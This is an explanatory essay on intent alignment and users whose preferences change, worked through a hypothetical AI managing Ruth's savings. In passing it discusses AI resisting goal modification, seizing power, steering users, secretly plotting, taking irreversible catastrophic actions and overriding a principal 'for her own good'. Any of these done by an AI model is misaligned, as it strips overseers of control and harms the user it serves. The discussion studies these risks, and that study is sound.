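# Does Intent Alignment Cover Users Whose Beliefs and Preferences Change?

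## What intent alignment requires of an AI

AI alignment is the field of research on how to build AI systems whose aims agree with what people want from them. Intent alignment is a narrower idea within that field. An AI is intent-aligned when it is trying to do what its user wants, whether or not it succeeds. The user here is the person whose intent counts. Some writers call her the operator or the principal, and in formulas she is often H, for human.

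It is hard to align an AI with its users because they learn new facts, lose interest in things they once cared about, give contradictory instructions, and often misunderstand how the AI makes its choices. Researchers disagree about whether an AI that sincerely tries to do what its user intends would handle these difficulties automatically, or whether its designers must specify an additional property and then train or prove it separately.

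### A narrow sense of a crowded word

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) point out in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* that alignment is a relation, so anyone who uses the word needs to say what has to agree with what. They describe three common answers. Many engineers call a model aligned when it reliably carries out the tasks people give it, and misaligned to the extent that it invents facts. Researchers concerned with society look at a system in the setting where people use it, and call it misaligned if it creates or worsens undesirable trends. Others fear that very capable systems will pursue ends contrary to human interests and escape human control, so they want to align whatever the system optimizes for.

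Intent alignment is closest to this worry about control, because both concern what an AI aims at rather than how well it performs. But intent alignment requires more than the absence of a takeover, because the AI has to aim at what a particular person wants.

The difference matters in practice. Suppose a company trains its model to invent fewer facts. Its engineers would consider the model better aligned, but Jha and colleagues note that someone worried about takeover may object to the same improvement, because it would make a system with bad aims more capable. Whether extra ability is good depends on what the system uses it for, which is a reason to treat ability and aims separately from the start.

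### Christiano's definition

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls an AI, A, aligned with an operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." He had earlier used "the alignment problem" for the task of building systems that share human values, including finding out what those values are. His 2018 definition is narrower, covering the problem of getting an AI to try to do the right thing but not the problem of working out what the right thing is. On AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk research, he used the more specific name "intent alignment" for the same property.

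He compares an aligned AI to a human assistant who tries as hard as she can to do what H wants. She is aligned with H, but she can still misunderstand an instruction, fail to see that an action has a bad side effect, or see the side effect and not realize that H would mind it. She can even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. These mistakes don't make her less aligned, because alignment is about her motives. Learning everything about H would make her a better assistant, but it wouldn't make her more aligned.

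Intent alignment requires some minimum ability, because talking about an assistant's motives means little if it cannot recognize H or communicate with her.

### Apples and oranges

The sentence "the AI is trying to do what she wants" has two readings. On the *de dicto* reading ("about what is said"), the description "what she wants" is part of the AI's aim, so the AI tries to find out what fits that description and to do it. On the *de re* reading ("about the thing"), the sentence means that there is a particular thing she in fact wants, and the AI is aiming at that thing.

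Christiano uses an example to distinguish the *de re* and *de dicto* readings of the claim that an assistant is trying to do what H wants. The assistant thinks that H likes apples and goes out to buy some, but H prefers oranges. The claim is false when read *de re*, because H wants oranges and the assistant is trying to buy apples. It is true when read *de dicto*, because the assistant is buying apples only as a way of doing what H wants. Christiano means his definition *de dicto*, so he calls this assistant aligned, though he allows that the *de re* reading would be defensible.

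One way to tell the two kinds of aim apart is to correct the assistant's mistake. An assistant with the *de dicto* aim puts the apples back once it learns about the oranges, while one that just wants to buy apples has no reason to.

This is also why the definition looks promising for users who change. Suppose an AI's builders gave it the fixed goal of fetching oranges when H wanted oranges. It passes the *de re* check today, but if H stops wanting oranges next year, it will fail even though it hasn't changed. A *de dicto* aim to do whatever H wants would no longer require fetching them. This aim also covers how the AI learns her preferences. An aligned AI tries to clarify them in the way H wants, which includes deciding when a question is worth interrupting her. But the aim helps only as far as the AI understands what "what she wants" refers to, and while H is changing her mind, that phrase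 could refer to several things.

### What Christiano leaves out, and what he leaves unclear

Christiano deliberately leaves lack of knowledge and skill out of the definition, along with moral and psychological errors, such as misjudging what is right or how H will feel about a result. He counts fixing such errors as part of alignment only insofar as it helps get the AI to try to do what H wants. He excluded these problems because they seemed to him much less urgent and would probably need quite different techniques.

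In the discussion under the post, Wei Dai, a regular critic of Christiano's approach, objected to the first of these. The definition excludes from "alignment" the problems of helping people understand their own values and protecting those values against manipulation by other AIs, and Dai thought both were crucial and urgent. Christiano conceded that a definition should not be used to settle research priorities and that he should not have written the sentence, but he still wanted a separate word for the separate problem. That seems reasonable, but it means the definition leaves out much of what makes changeable users difficult.

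Christiano also admits that two words in his definition are unclear, one of which is "trying". He thinks it is a mistake to say that a trained system tries to achieve whatever its training rewarded. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, yet people do not try to maximize it. By the same reasoning, training a model on users' approval does not show that the model is trying to do what users want.

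Christiano finds "what H wants" even more problematic, and he counts clarifying it as part of the alignment problem. Dai pressed this point with a case in which H is wrong about her own deeper values and therefore wants the AI to do something harmful. An AI that tries to do it seems to be aligned in Christiano's sense. But it would not be aligned as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early research group in the field, used the word, because the institute required that a system reliably pursue beneficial goals.

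Christiano answered that by "want" he had always meant an idealization, admittedly hard to define, of what H wants. He argued that people already idealize a little in ordinary English, since they say a helper made a mistake if the helper fails to mention a consideration that would completely change H's view of what she wanted. Dai replied that "want" in everyday use means someone's current understanding of what she wants, and that readers would remain confused unless writers added an adjective.

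Dai is right about the usage, and the meaning of "want" also affects what intent alignment offers a user. If "want" means what H would say today, intent alignment is fairly easy to understand but offers little to a user who is mistaken. If it means what she would want after some process of correction and reflection, intent alignment offers a great deal, but the hard part is then describing that process, which Christiano leaves open.

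### Motivation and competence

In the most influential reply to the post, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah read the definition as a proposal for dividing up the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. The usual approach was to define the right behaviour, often as a utility function (a rule that scores every outcome), and then look for a system that would achieve it. Shah called this the definition-optimization split. He contrasted it with a motivation-competence split, in which researchers first build an AI that is trying to do what its user wants and then make it capable enough to do it.

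He preferred the second division for several reasons. People seem able to manage the motivation part. It is easy to imagine someone who honestly tries to help a friend, but very hard to imagine someone who could work out the best possible behaviour for that friend's goals. Errors also seemed less dangerous to him under this division. A powerful optimizer given a slightly wrong goal can produce a result far from what anyone wanted, whereas a slightly wrong motive might do limited damage. He relied here on Christiano's argument about corrigibility, an AI's disposition to let people correct it. The division also leaves room for conversation. A goal that designers fix in advance has no natural place for a user who keeps talking to the AI, and a user whose beliefs and preferences change will have more to say later.

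Shah also listed drawbacks. The split is informal, whereas the older one can draw on the mathematics of agents that maximize expected utility, and researchers had done little work with the newer split. He suspected that many researchers would argue that any sufficiently intelligent system behaves like such a maximizer anyway, so the old problems would return, but he did not find that argument compelling.

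Dai doubted that motivation and competence can be cleanly separated, and offered an example. An AI that perfectly imitates a well-meaning person is made more competent by being given access to an oracle, a superintelligent system that only answers questions. The imitation carelessly asks an unsafe question, the oracle starts optimizing for something malign while working on the answer, and disaster follows. Shah at first called this a plain failure of competence, since the imitation neither wanted nor foresaw the disaster. Dai pointed out that the combined system had by then stopped trying to do what H wants. Shah agreed that the combination has no single motivation and that, if he had to judge it as one system, it fails on motivation. Christiano concluded that the combination is not aligned in situations where the person would ask such questions.

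So the answer depends on what counts as "the AI". For a user, it makes sense to count the whole system that acts on her behalf, including any other model it consults. She deals with all of it, so good intentions in only the part that speaks to her do little for her.

### Ruth and her money

The later arguments use one example. Ruth is forty-five when she puts an AI assistant in charge of her savings. It can trade, pay her bills and move money between her accounts, and it writes to her once a month. The arrangement lasts thirty years, during which four things go wrong or at least become complicated.

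- Ruth believes that bond funds cannot lose money and tells the assistant to keep her reserve in one. Years later she learns that bond prices fall when interest rates rise. She wanted a safe reserve all along, and only her belief about how to get one has changed.
- At forty-five she lives cheaply so that she can leave money to her nephews. At sixty-two she would rather buy a boat. No new fact has corrected her; she wants something different.
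- She has told the assistant never to sell at a loss, and also to keep a year's expenses in cash at all times. In a bad year it can obey one rule only by breaking the other.
- After a crash she asks what would have happened if the assistant had acted differently. Ruth thinks of this as a question about her own decision years ago, when she chose a cautious manager and not a bold one. The assistant plans by comparing one order with another on a given morning.

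The case also helps distinguish some terms that people often use interchangeably. An instruction is what Ruth tells the assistant to do, such as never to sell at a loss. An intention is what she means to achieve by that instruction, perhaps that nobody should sell her shares in a panic. A preference ranks one thing above another, as when she would rather have the boat than leave a larger estate. Her values are the more lasting concerns behind her preferences, such as independence or care for her family. A belief is something she thinks is true, including what she thinks is good for her own plans.

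The assistant may try to do what Ruth wants and fail. For example, it may sell shares because it thinks she needs cash for a new roof, when she has already paid the builder. A different assistant that cares only about its commission might do what she wants without trying to, if the trades that earn commission happen to be the ones she would have chosen through ten years of rising markets. Her statements would look excellent, but she couldn't tell from them what the assistant would do once the trades that earn commission were no longer the ones she wanted. Some researchers reserve the term "outcome alignment" for actually producing what people want.

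### Three possible sources

Any feature that Ruth wants her assistant to have could come from the assistant's motive alone, from its motive plus competence, or only from a separate guarantee.

An assistant needs only the right motive to deal honestly. If it is trying to do what Ruth wants, it will not quietly move her savings into an account of its own, however little it knows about finance. To prepare a correct tax return, it must also know tax law, but the motive and that knowledge are enough. Suppose Ruth also wants an assurance that no more than a tenth of her savings can leave her accounts in a day, even when the assistant has badly misjudged her wishes. A skilful, well-meaning assistant will rarely come near the limit, but its skill and motive cannot guarantee that it stays within the limit when it is wrong. Somebody has to specify the limit, then build a mechanism that enforces it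 or prove that it holds.

This three-way test is original to this report. Motive and competence come from Shah's split, but neither he nor Christiano sorts cases this way.

"Competence" needs a narrow definition here. If it included knowing everything about Ruth and the world, almost any failure would be a failure of competence, and the test would no longer distinguish between cases. A more useful definition covers only what an assistant would learn anyway in becoming good at its job. Thirty years of managing money will teach it a lot about bonds. It is much less obvious that they will also teach it which of Ruth's changes of heart she would stand by on reflection, and anyone who claims that they will needs to argue for it. The result of the test can also depend on what "want" means. If Ruth wants her reserve in bonds because she thinks they are safe, an assistant that complies without comment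 is doing what she wants in the everyday sense, but in Christiano's idealized sense it may be making a mistake.

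## The case that a well-meaning AI needs no further guarantees, and the case against

Shah and Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist who had written a critical review of Christiano's post, debated under the post whether good intentions are enough. Shah claimed that intent alignment covers a large share of the ways an AI could go badly wrong. Kosoy replied that if so, she should be able to take a full design for a safe AI and pick out the parts that intent alignment requires. As an example, she listed fourteen features of dialogic reinforcement learning, her scheme in which an AI learns by asking its user questions. Some of them deal with a user who doesn't answer, who answers inconsistently, or whose beliefs or preferences change. Another translates counterfactuals (claims about what would happen if things were different) from the user's terms into the AI's. Kosoy could not tell which of these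 features an intent-aligned AI needed.

Shah answered that designers should aim for intent alignment and that much of the list would then follow. In his view, an AI that is trying to help its user should cope when she is silent, is inconsistent, or changes her beliefs and preferences, though not in every possible situation. He thought only one feature on the list, the translation of counterfactuals, might be important and yet fall outside intent alignment. Kosoy replied that she didn't understand his answer and doubted that the format suited further discussion of it.

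### The argument in steps

Shah gave his conclusion without spelling out the reasoning. Applied to Ruth, it would run roughly like this:

1. Ruth wants an assistant that keeps up with her when she changes her mind.
2. Her assistant is intent-aligned, so it is trying to do what she wants.
3. Therefore it is trying to keep up with her changes of mind.
4. If it is also competent, it will usually succeed.

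This argument is attractive because nobody has to list in advance all the ways Ruth might change over thirty years, and because the same reasoning applies to honesty, discretion and anything else she would like from an assistant.

As it stands, though, the argument is invalid. An assistant with the *de dicto* aim of doing what its user wants will pursue a particular thing only if it believes the user wants that thing. Christiano's well-meaning assistant went out for apples when H wanted oranges because it believed H wanted apples. So Ruth's assistant will try to keep up with her only if it also believes that she wants it to.

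That extra premise is easy to grant in its general form, because any system trained on a lot of human writing will have learned that people dislike being held to things they no longer believe or want. It is harder to say how much detail the assistant has to get right, and whether an early mistake will shrink or grow.

### Why a rough idea of the user may be enough

Christiano had already argued in *Corrigibility* (2017), the year before he defined alignment, that a rough idea is enough. He considers an agent that is "benign", meaning that it optimizes according to its overseer's preferences, and "act-based", meaning that it follows her short-term preferences. Those normally include wanting the agent to help her find and correct mistakes in its design, keep her informed, help her clarify what she prefers, and leave her in control of her resources. Christiano calls all of this corrigibility,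 so he uses the word to mean much more than respect for an off switch. He claims that a benign act-based agent will be corrigible if its overseer wants it to be, and that if she is generally unhappy with how corrigible it is, it has misjudged her preferences.

Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost all AI systems will protect their goals from modification, and other researchers responded by looking for ways to remove that incentive. Christiano thinks act-based agents are generally an exception, because the overseer prefers that her AI not resist modification and the AI follows her preferences. It turns off when she presses the off switch because she prefers that it does, so it doesn't need carefully balanced incentives.

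He also thinks the agent needs to know very little about its user. Even without an accurate model of her, it can predict that she wants a machine to stop when she presses "off" and that she doesn't want it to lie to her. Suppose an AI chooses its actions by predicting how happy its user would say she was with each one. If it is considering an action because the action would mislead her, predicting her objection is simple compared with devising the deception. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had suggested that such judgments look easy only from a human point of view. Christiano disagreed and expected smarter systems to get better at predicting their overseers.

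The essay's larger claim is that corrigibility has a "broad basin of attraction", meaning that an agent that starts out close enough to corrigible tends to become more so. An ordinary agent prefers to build successors that share its own preferences, so a distortion in the first agent's preferences persists and may get worse. A corrigible agent prefers successors that share its *overseer's* preferences. Even if it knows those preferences only approximately, it knows that she would want the approximation improved. Designers therefore need to get only close enough for corrigibility to take hold. Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine, and the older picture to crossing a balance beam.

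For a user like Ruth, this is probably the derivation's best feature, because it also covers mistakes nobody foresaw. If the assistant has wrongly concluded that she cares more about low fees than about safety, it will help her discover and correct the error.

But Christiano hedges the claim heavily. He limits most of the discussion to situations like those the AI met in training, and he grants that a learned disposition to be corrigible doesn't protect us adequately if the learning breaks down in other situations. He accepts that some small changes to a mind would push it out of the basin. He also excludes agents that accept correction only as a means to an end. Suppose an AI pursues what it takes to be Ruth's long-term values and lets her correct it because that usually serves those values. If its picture of them differs slightly from what she would conclude on reflection, the AI and Ruth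 become adversaries, and it no longer has a reason to accept her correction.

In the bowl analogy, the overseer's preferences also stay fixed while the AI's estimate of them improves, but Ruth's change. An act-based assistant would always follow her latest preferences, but that is one policy among several, and she may not like it.

### Well-meant disasters

The argument adds competence at the end because an AI can try to help and still fail. Kosoy's main objection to Christiano was that a well-meaning AI's failures need not be small or random. In her example, an AI called Alpha works for a user, and Beta is a malicious superintelligence. Alpha becomes convinced that it is probably in a simulation run by Beta. Still meaning well, it then takes an irreversible action that makes sense if it is in the simulation and is catastrophic if it isn't.

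Shah thought this was possible in theory but would be surprising, especially in a system trained to be corrigible. If Alpha can predict that the user would tell it not to take the irreversible action, then going ahead is not corrigible, and it would be hard to call it intent-aligned either. Kosoy answered that Alpha might not predict this, because the user would say yes in the world Alpha thinks it lives in. She took Shah's appeal to corrigibility as a concession that intent alignment was not enough without a further condition.

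Part of the disagreement was over how much protection is worth waiting for. Shah illustrated his view with a coin that will be flipped 21 times, where you have to say whether there were more heads than tails. You could build machine A, which is easy to make but has a 1% chance of misreporting each flip. Or you could try to build machine B, which never errs but has only a 50% chance of being finished in time. Shah says A is much the better plan, and the arithmetic supports him. A single misreported flip matters only when the count is close, so A gives the right answer about 97% of the time. Relying on B gives the right answer 75% of the time, assuming you guess if it isn't ready.

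Shah warned that the example was not a proper model of intent alignment, and it leaves out the feature that worried Kosoy. Machine A does well because its errors are independent and mostly don't matter, whereas Alpha's errors all come from one false belief and are in the same direction. In Ruth's case, an assistant that occasionally misreads a message is like machine A. An assistant that assumes she only has moods and never really changes her mind is like Alpha, and will get every one of her changes wrong.

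Kosoy also made a more basic point. An AI could have a symbol in its internal language for the "true reward", defined as whatever the user truly wants, and maximize its expected true reward. By that description it is intent-aligned, and anything bad it does is an innocent mistake. But what it does depends on its prior, the beliefs it starts from. Unless the designers build specific assumptions about the true reward into the prior, Kosoy says, such an agent "can be anything at all." It might believe that Ruth truly wants to be poor, and that she complains about being poor because she enjoys complaining.

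She asked a similar question about inverse reinforcement learning, a technique that infers people's goals from their behaviour. If its assumptions about how people behave are so poor that it infers entirely the wrong goals, is the system still trying to do what the user wants, and just mistaken about what that is? Going by her description, Shah said no, though he could see that the case was fuzzy.

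Dai had raised much the same problem with Christiano in an earlier discussion. Dai thought some errors in learning a person's values must be so severe that we would no longer say the AI is trying to do what she wants, but didn't know which. Christiano had no formal definition, but he contrasted two cases. An AI that overlooks a moral problem is still trying to do what she wants, though it makes a moral error. If an AI secretly plots to kill everyone, it hides the plot because it knows she would object, so it is not trying to do what she wants.

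Christiano's contrast works well for cases of bad faith, such as an assistant that hides its commissions from Ruth. It doesn't help with an assistant that is sincere but has absurd beliefs about her, and the derivation fails for such an assistant. Defenders of the argument therefore have to count a minimum of sensible belief about users as part of intent alignment. They can reasonably do so, since Christiano already requires some minimum ability before he will talk about alignment. But then somebody has to decide what the minimum is and check that the AI meets it.

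Kosoy would rather do the checking by proving what she calls a subjective regret bound, which limits the user's losses as judged by the user's own values. Shah replied that such a proof also depends on assumptions about the AI's prior. Kosoy agreed, and said the proof is useful for showing whether those assumptions are enough.

### What the user wants done about her changes

The argument also assumes that Ruth has a settled wish about how her assistant should treat her changes of mind, but most people have probably never formed one. Shah acknowledged a similar limit when he and Dai discussed whether AI systems would help humanity with difficult questions about its own values. He expected a well-motivated AI to help if the people in charge of it agreed that those questions need work. He was very pessimistic otherwise, since an AI that learns its goals from its operators would probably learn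 that the work isn't needed. Likewise, if Ruth doesn't care whether her assistant checks that her old instructions still suit her, its aim of doing what she wants gives it little reason to check.

The answer depends on what "wants" means. A commenter on Christiano's post, green_leaf, asked whether the word already allows for the possibility that H will change his mind on discovering that his wants contradict his deeper values and, if so, how this broader kind of wanting is defined. Dai had been puzzled by something similar. Christiano spoke of people having preferences about how their values evolve, and "values" there seemed to Dai to mean people's current understanding of their values, since it makes little sense to want your true values to change.

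On the broad meaning, what Ruth wants at forty-five already includes everything she would want after each justified change of mind, so the assistant has nothing to keep up with. Her decision at sixty-two to buy a boat is just new evidence about what she wanted all along, and the assistant might even conclude that the decision is a mistake and that she doesn't really want the boat. On the narrow meaning, what she wants is whatever she would say she wants today, so to keep up, the assistant only has to keep asking or watching her.

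The argument can be defended using either meaning, but it runs into trouble when it switches between them. An AI could plausibly track what Ruth would say today, and it is reassuring to think that an AI is serving what she would want on reflection, but a reason to believe the first is not a reason to believe the second.

Christiano accepts that alignment in the broad sense does not bring corrigibility with it. He told Dai that if he gave an AI an indirect definition of his long-term values and it effectively optimized for them, it would probably take power away from him in the short term in order to expand faster and improve his safety. He would call that AI aligned but not corrigible. His intuition was that corrigibility implies alignment, but not the reverse. Ruth's version of this AI works out that she cares most deeply about security in old age, and moves her savings into a trust that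 she can't open until she is eighty. It may be right about her, but she can't buy the boat, and she can't correct the assistant if it is wrong. This is why the derivation in *Corrigibility* applies to act-based agents, which act on short-term preferences.

Even when a user's wish is settled and its meaning is fixed, the assistant has other wishes to serve. A commenter on Beth Barnes's 2021 call for work on alignment evaluations illustrated this with computer code. Under the proposal being discussed, a model is misaligned if it writes buggy code when it could have written working code and can tell that the user wants working code. But the commenter pointed out that the user prefers working code only if everything else is equal. She might also want it to be short, clear, elegant and free of profanity. We can't conclude that the model is misaligned until we know it could have done better on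 her preferences as a whole. The commenter applied the same argument to corrigibility, transparency and honesty: people usually want each of these, other things being equal, so an intent-aligned system doesn't guarantee any one of them. A reply accepted the condition but expected it would seldom change the verdict on models of the time.

So the assistant's motive implies at most that it will try to keep up with Ruth as she changes, as much as she wants it to, given everything else she wants, including few interruptions and low costs. An assistant that asks once a year whether her goals have changed, and misses a change in between, may have balanced these wants exactly as she would have. People usually want this kind of help. But the motive can't guarantee anything that has to hold without exception, because a well-meaning assistant is free to sacrifice it for other things she wants.

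### Does anyone have an intent to align with?

The objections so far concern what an AI would do with Ruth's intent. Joe Rogero's 2025 essay *Intent alignment seems incoherent* questions whether such an intent exists. It belongs to a sequence, *Against Muddling Through*, that criticizes plans to have AI systems do most of the work of aligning later AI systems. Such plans often assume that the early systems will be "mostly" aligned with their developers' intent. Rogero says he has an inkling of what full alignment with someone's values might mean, but can't make sense of being mostly aligned with their intent, because neither people nor institutions have a single coherent intent.

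He works through what people seem to expect of such an AI. The instructions it follows are in human language and therefore ambiguous, so it must either settle each ambiguity in a way its developers would endorse or ask. "Optimize this processor" shouldn't lead to a hacky shortcut, let alone a scheme for covering the Earth in processors. If it asks, the reply contains new ambiguities, so it must choose when to stop asking and act, without being gravely mistaken about what its developers meant. Instructions also conflict, as "summarize this document" does with "don't leave out anything important". The AI has to foresee how its developers would make the trade-off in extreme cases they have never met, or recognize those cases and ask about them. Finally, it has to follow the spirit of a request, which sometimes means refusing something its developers asked for because they would hate the result.

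The strongest version of his argument starts from the claim that every item on the list depends on what the developers would say if they understood the situation better than they do. Applying that standard consistently, including in the hard cases, leads to their extrapolated volition, or what they would want if they knew more, thought longer and were more the people they wished to be (usually called coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV). If the standard is applied only partway, the AI's aims will at some point diverge from what the developers want. Rogero strongly expects that to happen by the time an AI is better at alignment research than the best humans. He allows that there may be a workable middle region, but says he has no clear picture of its limits or of how anyone would confirm that a system was inside it.

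The short proposal *Alignment* aims for extrapolated volition directly. It would give a very capable language model the goal of doing what a particular person, "having considered this carefully for a while, would have wanted you to do." That person is taken as they were before superintelligence existed. *Alignment* argues that alignment is difficult because it involves trying to control something that can manipulate you, and so recommends not trying to control it. Tying the AI to an earlier person's judgment would prevent the AI from changing that judgment, but it would also prevent the person from changing it. If the assistant consults Ruth as she was at forty-five, she gets the boat only if her younger self, after careful thought, would have wanted her money to follow her later tastes. "For a while" is also vague, and a week of reflection could lead to a different answer than a decade would.

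Rogero is right that an AI can't read Ruth's intent off her words and has to fill in a great deal. It is less clear that it has to keep filling in until it reaches CEV. He concedes in a footnote that the difference between an AI that corrects for a user's errors and one that doesn't is a matter of degree, which seems to help the other side. When Ruth writes the wrong year on a form, her accountant notices and asks whether she meant the current year. The accountant resolves hundreds of ambiguities like this without any theory of an ideal Ruth, and stops asking when the remaining doubt is too small to be worth her time.

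An accountant's answers will sometimes differ from the ones his client would give on reflection, but she can tolerate this because she can overrule him. Rogero says that he is not talking about corrigibility, at least not explicitly. But Christiano relies on the power to overrule to keep an AI's partial understanding from ending in disaster. Without that power, Rogero's argument is strong against any AI capable enough to act on its own understanding of people in cases they have never considered.

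### Following instructions instead

Rogero had quoted Seth Herd, a researcher who writes about aligning artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, AI that can do whatever intellectual work people can do). In a reply under the essay, Herd agreed that long-term intent alignment is close to incoherent, because people have few long-term intentions. He used "intent alignment" more narrowly, to mean following a particular person's instructions as she intended them, in the short term. He thought that was coherent, though not free of problems.

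Herd had set out the idea in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024). The AI learns what people tend to mean by what they say, and its only motive is to carry out instructions understood in that way. It doesn't try to learn what its user wants in any deep sense. It checks before doing anything consequential, so Herd calls the approach "do what I mean and check".

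His model for a well-meaning AI is a good employee. When her boss first asks her to prepare some reports, she confirms which ones she will prepare, where she will get the information and when she will finish. When he tells her to raise sales of one product, she doesn't do it by taking sales from another, because he may not want that. Even if she is certain that deep down he wants a holiday, she doesn't clear his calendar for a month without asking. When he tells her to set up a European division, she consults him about the possible plans before she commits the budget, because each plan creates some opportunities and rules out others.

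Intent alignment handles changes of mind better than it may seem to. Herd's AI has to aim at what its user would tell it now, what she has told it before and what she will tell it later. Her future instructions give it a reason to keep options open. An assistant that expects new orders from Ruth won't tie up all her savings for twenty years because of a single old message. When she wants the boat, she says so, and the assistant doesn't need to decide whether the new wish is wiser than the old one.

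Herd lists several dangers that the same feature creates. An AI that cares about carrying out future instructions might seize power so that it could carry out any instruction. It might steer its user toward giving the orders it prefers. Wanting to obey future orders also conflicts with shutting down now. Herd calls these problems nontrivial, and hopes that people would have time to question and rebuild such systems while they were still too weak for a failure to be deadly. He admits that the risks might rule the scheme out if capabilities rose fast.

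Restraint also has a downside for a user who is wrong and doesn't know it. Herd's employee leaves the calendar alone because the boss never asked for a holiday. An assistant with the same restraint will put Ruth's reserve in a bond fund because she said to. It will mention the risk only if it checks the reasons behind an order as well as the order's meaning and effects.

Rogero answered that short-term intent still runs into his original problem. He asked Herd to imagine a programmer hijacking the channel through which the AI receives its instructions. If the AI obeys the programmer, either it isn't smart enough to recognize the hack or it doesn't care much about what its actual developers intend. If it ignores the programmer, it must have some other way of working out what the developers intend, which they can inspect less easily than the official channel. Rogero thought an AI that handles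 such attacks robustly would be hard to distinguish from one that models its developers extremely well and is aligned with them for the long term.

It is even harder for an assistant to tell its user from an impostor when the user's preferences change. Suppose that Ruth, after seventeen years of thrift, writes to her assistant asking it to sell a third of her shares and pay a boatyard in Portugal. Given everything the assistant knows about her, a thief is more likely to have written that message than she is. The better the assistant understands her past preferences, the more confidently it will refuse the request, even if she did write it. A less suspicious assistant would serve her better when she really changes her mind, but it would also make her easier to rob.

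This doesn't require the assistant to go as far as extrapolated volition, contrary to what Rogero's argument would suggest. Banks face the problem every day without knowing what their customers would want on ideal reflection. They ring back on a known number, ask for a second signature and hold a large payment for a day. These measures work without anyone judging whether the customer's new wish is in character. A competent assistant might think of them itself, but Ruth would be unwise to rely on that, because the procedure has to work precisely when the assistant is mistaken about who is speaking.

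## When the user's beliefs change

Ruth writes to her assistant, "Keep fund A." She believes that A earns more than the alternative, fund B. She is right before fees, because A returns 6% a year and B returns 5.5%. But A charges 1.5% a year and B charges 0.2%, so she keeps 4.5% from A and would keep 5.3% from B. If those rates hold for twenty years, $100,000 will grow to about $241,000 in A or $281,000 in B. The assistant knows about the fees, but Ruth doesn't.

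### Obeying, switching or telling her

The assistant can obey her, move the money to B without telling her, or tell her about the fees and let her decide. Christiano's definition alone doesn't determine which it should do, because any of the three could be a sincere attempt to do what she wants, depending on what the assistant believes about her.

Obeying silently is the hardest option to defend. If the assistant knows that Ruth chose A for its returns, it also knows that keeping A defeats her purpose. As with the bond fund she thought was safe, an assistant that complies without comment does what she wants only in the everyday sense of "wants".

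An assistant that switches silently disregards Ruth's order to serve her reason for giving it, so it has to guess that reason correctly. Ruth may also like A because it holds no tobacco companies. If the assistant is 90% sure that she cares only about returns, one time in ten it will overrule a choice she made for a reason it hadn't considered. Even when the guess is right, she still believes that A is better and may recommend it to her nephews.

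Telling her works whatever her reason was, and takes a few minutes of her time. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, an aligned AI decides whether to ask H about apples and oranges by considering how much the decision matters to H, how confident it already is, and how annoying the question would be. The same considerations apply to volunteering a fact. A $40,000 difference is worth a message, but a $3 difference might need only a line in the monthly letter. If Ruth has said that she never wants to hear about fees again, an assistant that doesn't mention them could also be aligned.

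So intent alignment favours telling her in most cases, and the assistant needs no special guarantee to do it. It needs the right motive, the knowledge of fees that any money manager has, and some sense of what people like to be told. (Telling her is also a way of influencing her, which creates problems of its own.)

The harder cases come after she has read the message. She may reply that she understands the fees and still expects A to do better. Or she may agree on Monday to switch, go back to A on Thursday, and give no reason either time. The assistant then has to decide which of her beliefs to act on, and it isn't obvious that "what she wants" determines the choice.

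### An AI that asks what its user believes

Kosoy's Dialogic Reinforcement Learning is an attempt to answer this formally. In reinforcement learning, an AI learns to choose actions that bring it more reward. Designers usually write the reward, but in Kosoy's scheme the AI has to find out what counts as reward by questioning the user.

The AI asks its questions in a formal language that can describe the world as the AI sees it, including its own actions, the user's values, and anything that might manipulate her or make her answers unreliable. It might ask for the probability of a statement or the expected value of a quantity. Ruth couldn't read such a question, so the AI attaches a plain-English annotation containing an explanation of the question and an argument that the explanation is accurate. She can reject the annotation, or accept it and answer. Over time they build a shared vocabulary,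 defining each new concept in terms of ones she has already accepted. For example, they might define "safe reserve" first, and the AI could then use it in later questions.

Questions can do harm, for instance by misleading the person who answers them. Kosoy therefore has the AI pick its questions by quantilization, which means choosing at random from the better options instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. She assumes finding a useful question takes much less searching than finding a malicious one, so a mild search should turn up useful questions and rarely malicious ones. To catch misleading annotations, she suggests having the AI also write the best case against its own explanation.

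Kosoy judges the AI by its subjective regret, which she defines relative to the user's knowledge. Regret in this field is a shortfall, and has nothing to do with feeling sorry. To calculate it:

1. Take Ruth's values and Ruth's beliefs.
2. Work out the expected utility of the best policy by those values and beliefs. A policy is a complete rule for what to do in every situation.
3. Work out, in the same way, the expected utility of the policy that the AI in fact follows.
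4. Subtract the second figure from the first.

A subjective regret bound limits that difference. Kosoy wants the difference to shrink to zero as the AI plans over a longer and longer future. This is usually expressed with a discount factor, γ, a number below 1 that sets how much each period counts relative to the one before. As γ approaches 1, the early period in which the AI is still asking questions matters less and less. That is reasonable for a theory but less reassuring for Ruth, who has thirty years and might be unhappy if the first five went badly.

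An AI judged by what Ruth knows can still help correct her mistake about the funds, because her beliefs include views about what would count as evidence. If she thinks, as most people do, that a fund with higher fees leaves investors with less, then the fee schedule should move her towards B, and a policy that uses the schedule does better when judged by her own beliefs. The calculation relies on Bayes' theorem, the rule for how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. But if Ruth gives a probability of exactly zero to a bond fund losing money, no evidence that she thinks possible will raise it.

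Kosoy lets the user's knowledge refer to computations she can't carry out, so that this standard doesn't limit a very capable AI to its user's level. For example, Ruth can believe that a certain simulation would forecast interest rates well even if she can't run it, and the AI can run it for her.

Dialogic Reinforcement Learning remained a sketch, which Kosoy called preliminary. She had already proved a regret bound for a simpler setting, Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning, in which the AI can hand a decision to an advisor and only the advisor sees the reward. The bound is sublinear, meaning total regret grows more slowly than time, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. For the dialogic version, she posed a simplified problem as a starting point for other researchers. In it, an AI chooses one action on behalf of a user whose beliefs it doesn't know. Before acting, it can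 ask questions, each of which may produce an answer, produce nothing, or end the game with no reward. The problem is to find assumptions under which the AI gets close to the best action, as judged by the user's beliefs, with few questions. She also invited proofs that this is impossible.

Even in this small problem the user has one fixed set of beliefs for the AI to discover.

### Changing one's mind without evidence

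Kosoy calls users "fickle" when they change their minds in ways that new evidence may not explain. For example, on Monday Ruth might give A a 0.7 probability of beating B, and on Thursday a probability of 0.3, although she has read nothing in between.

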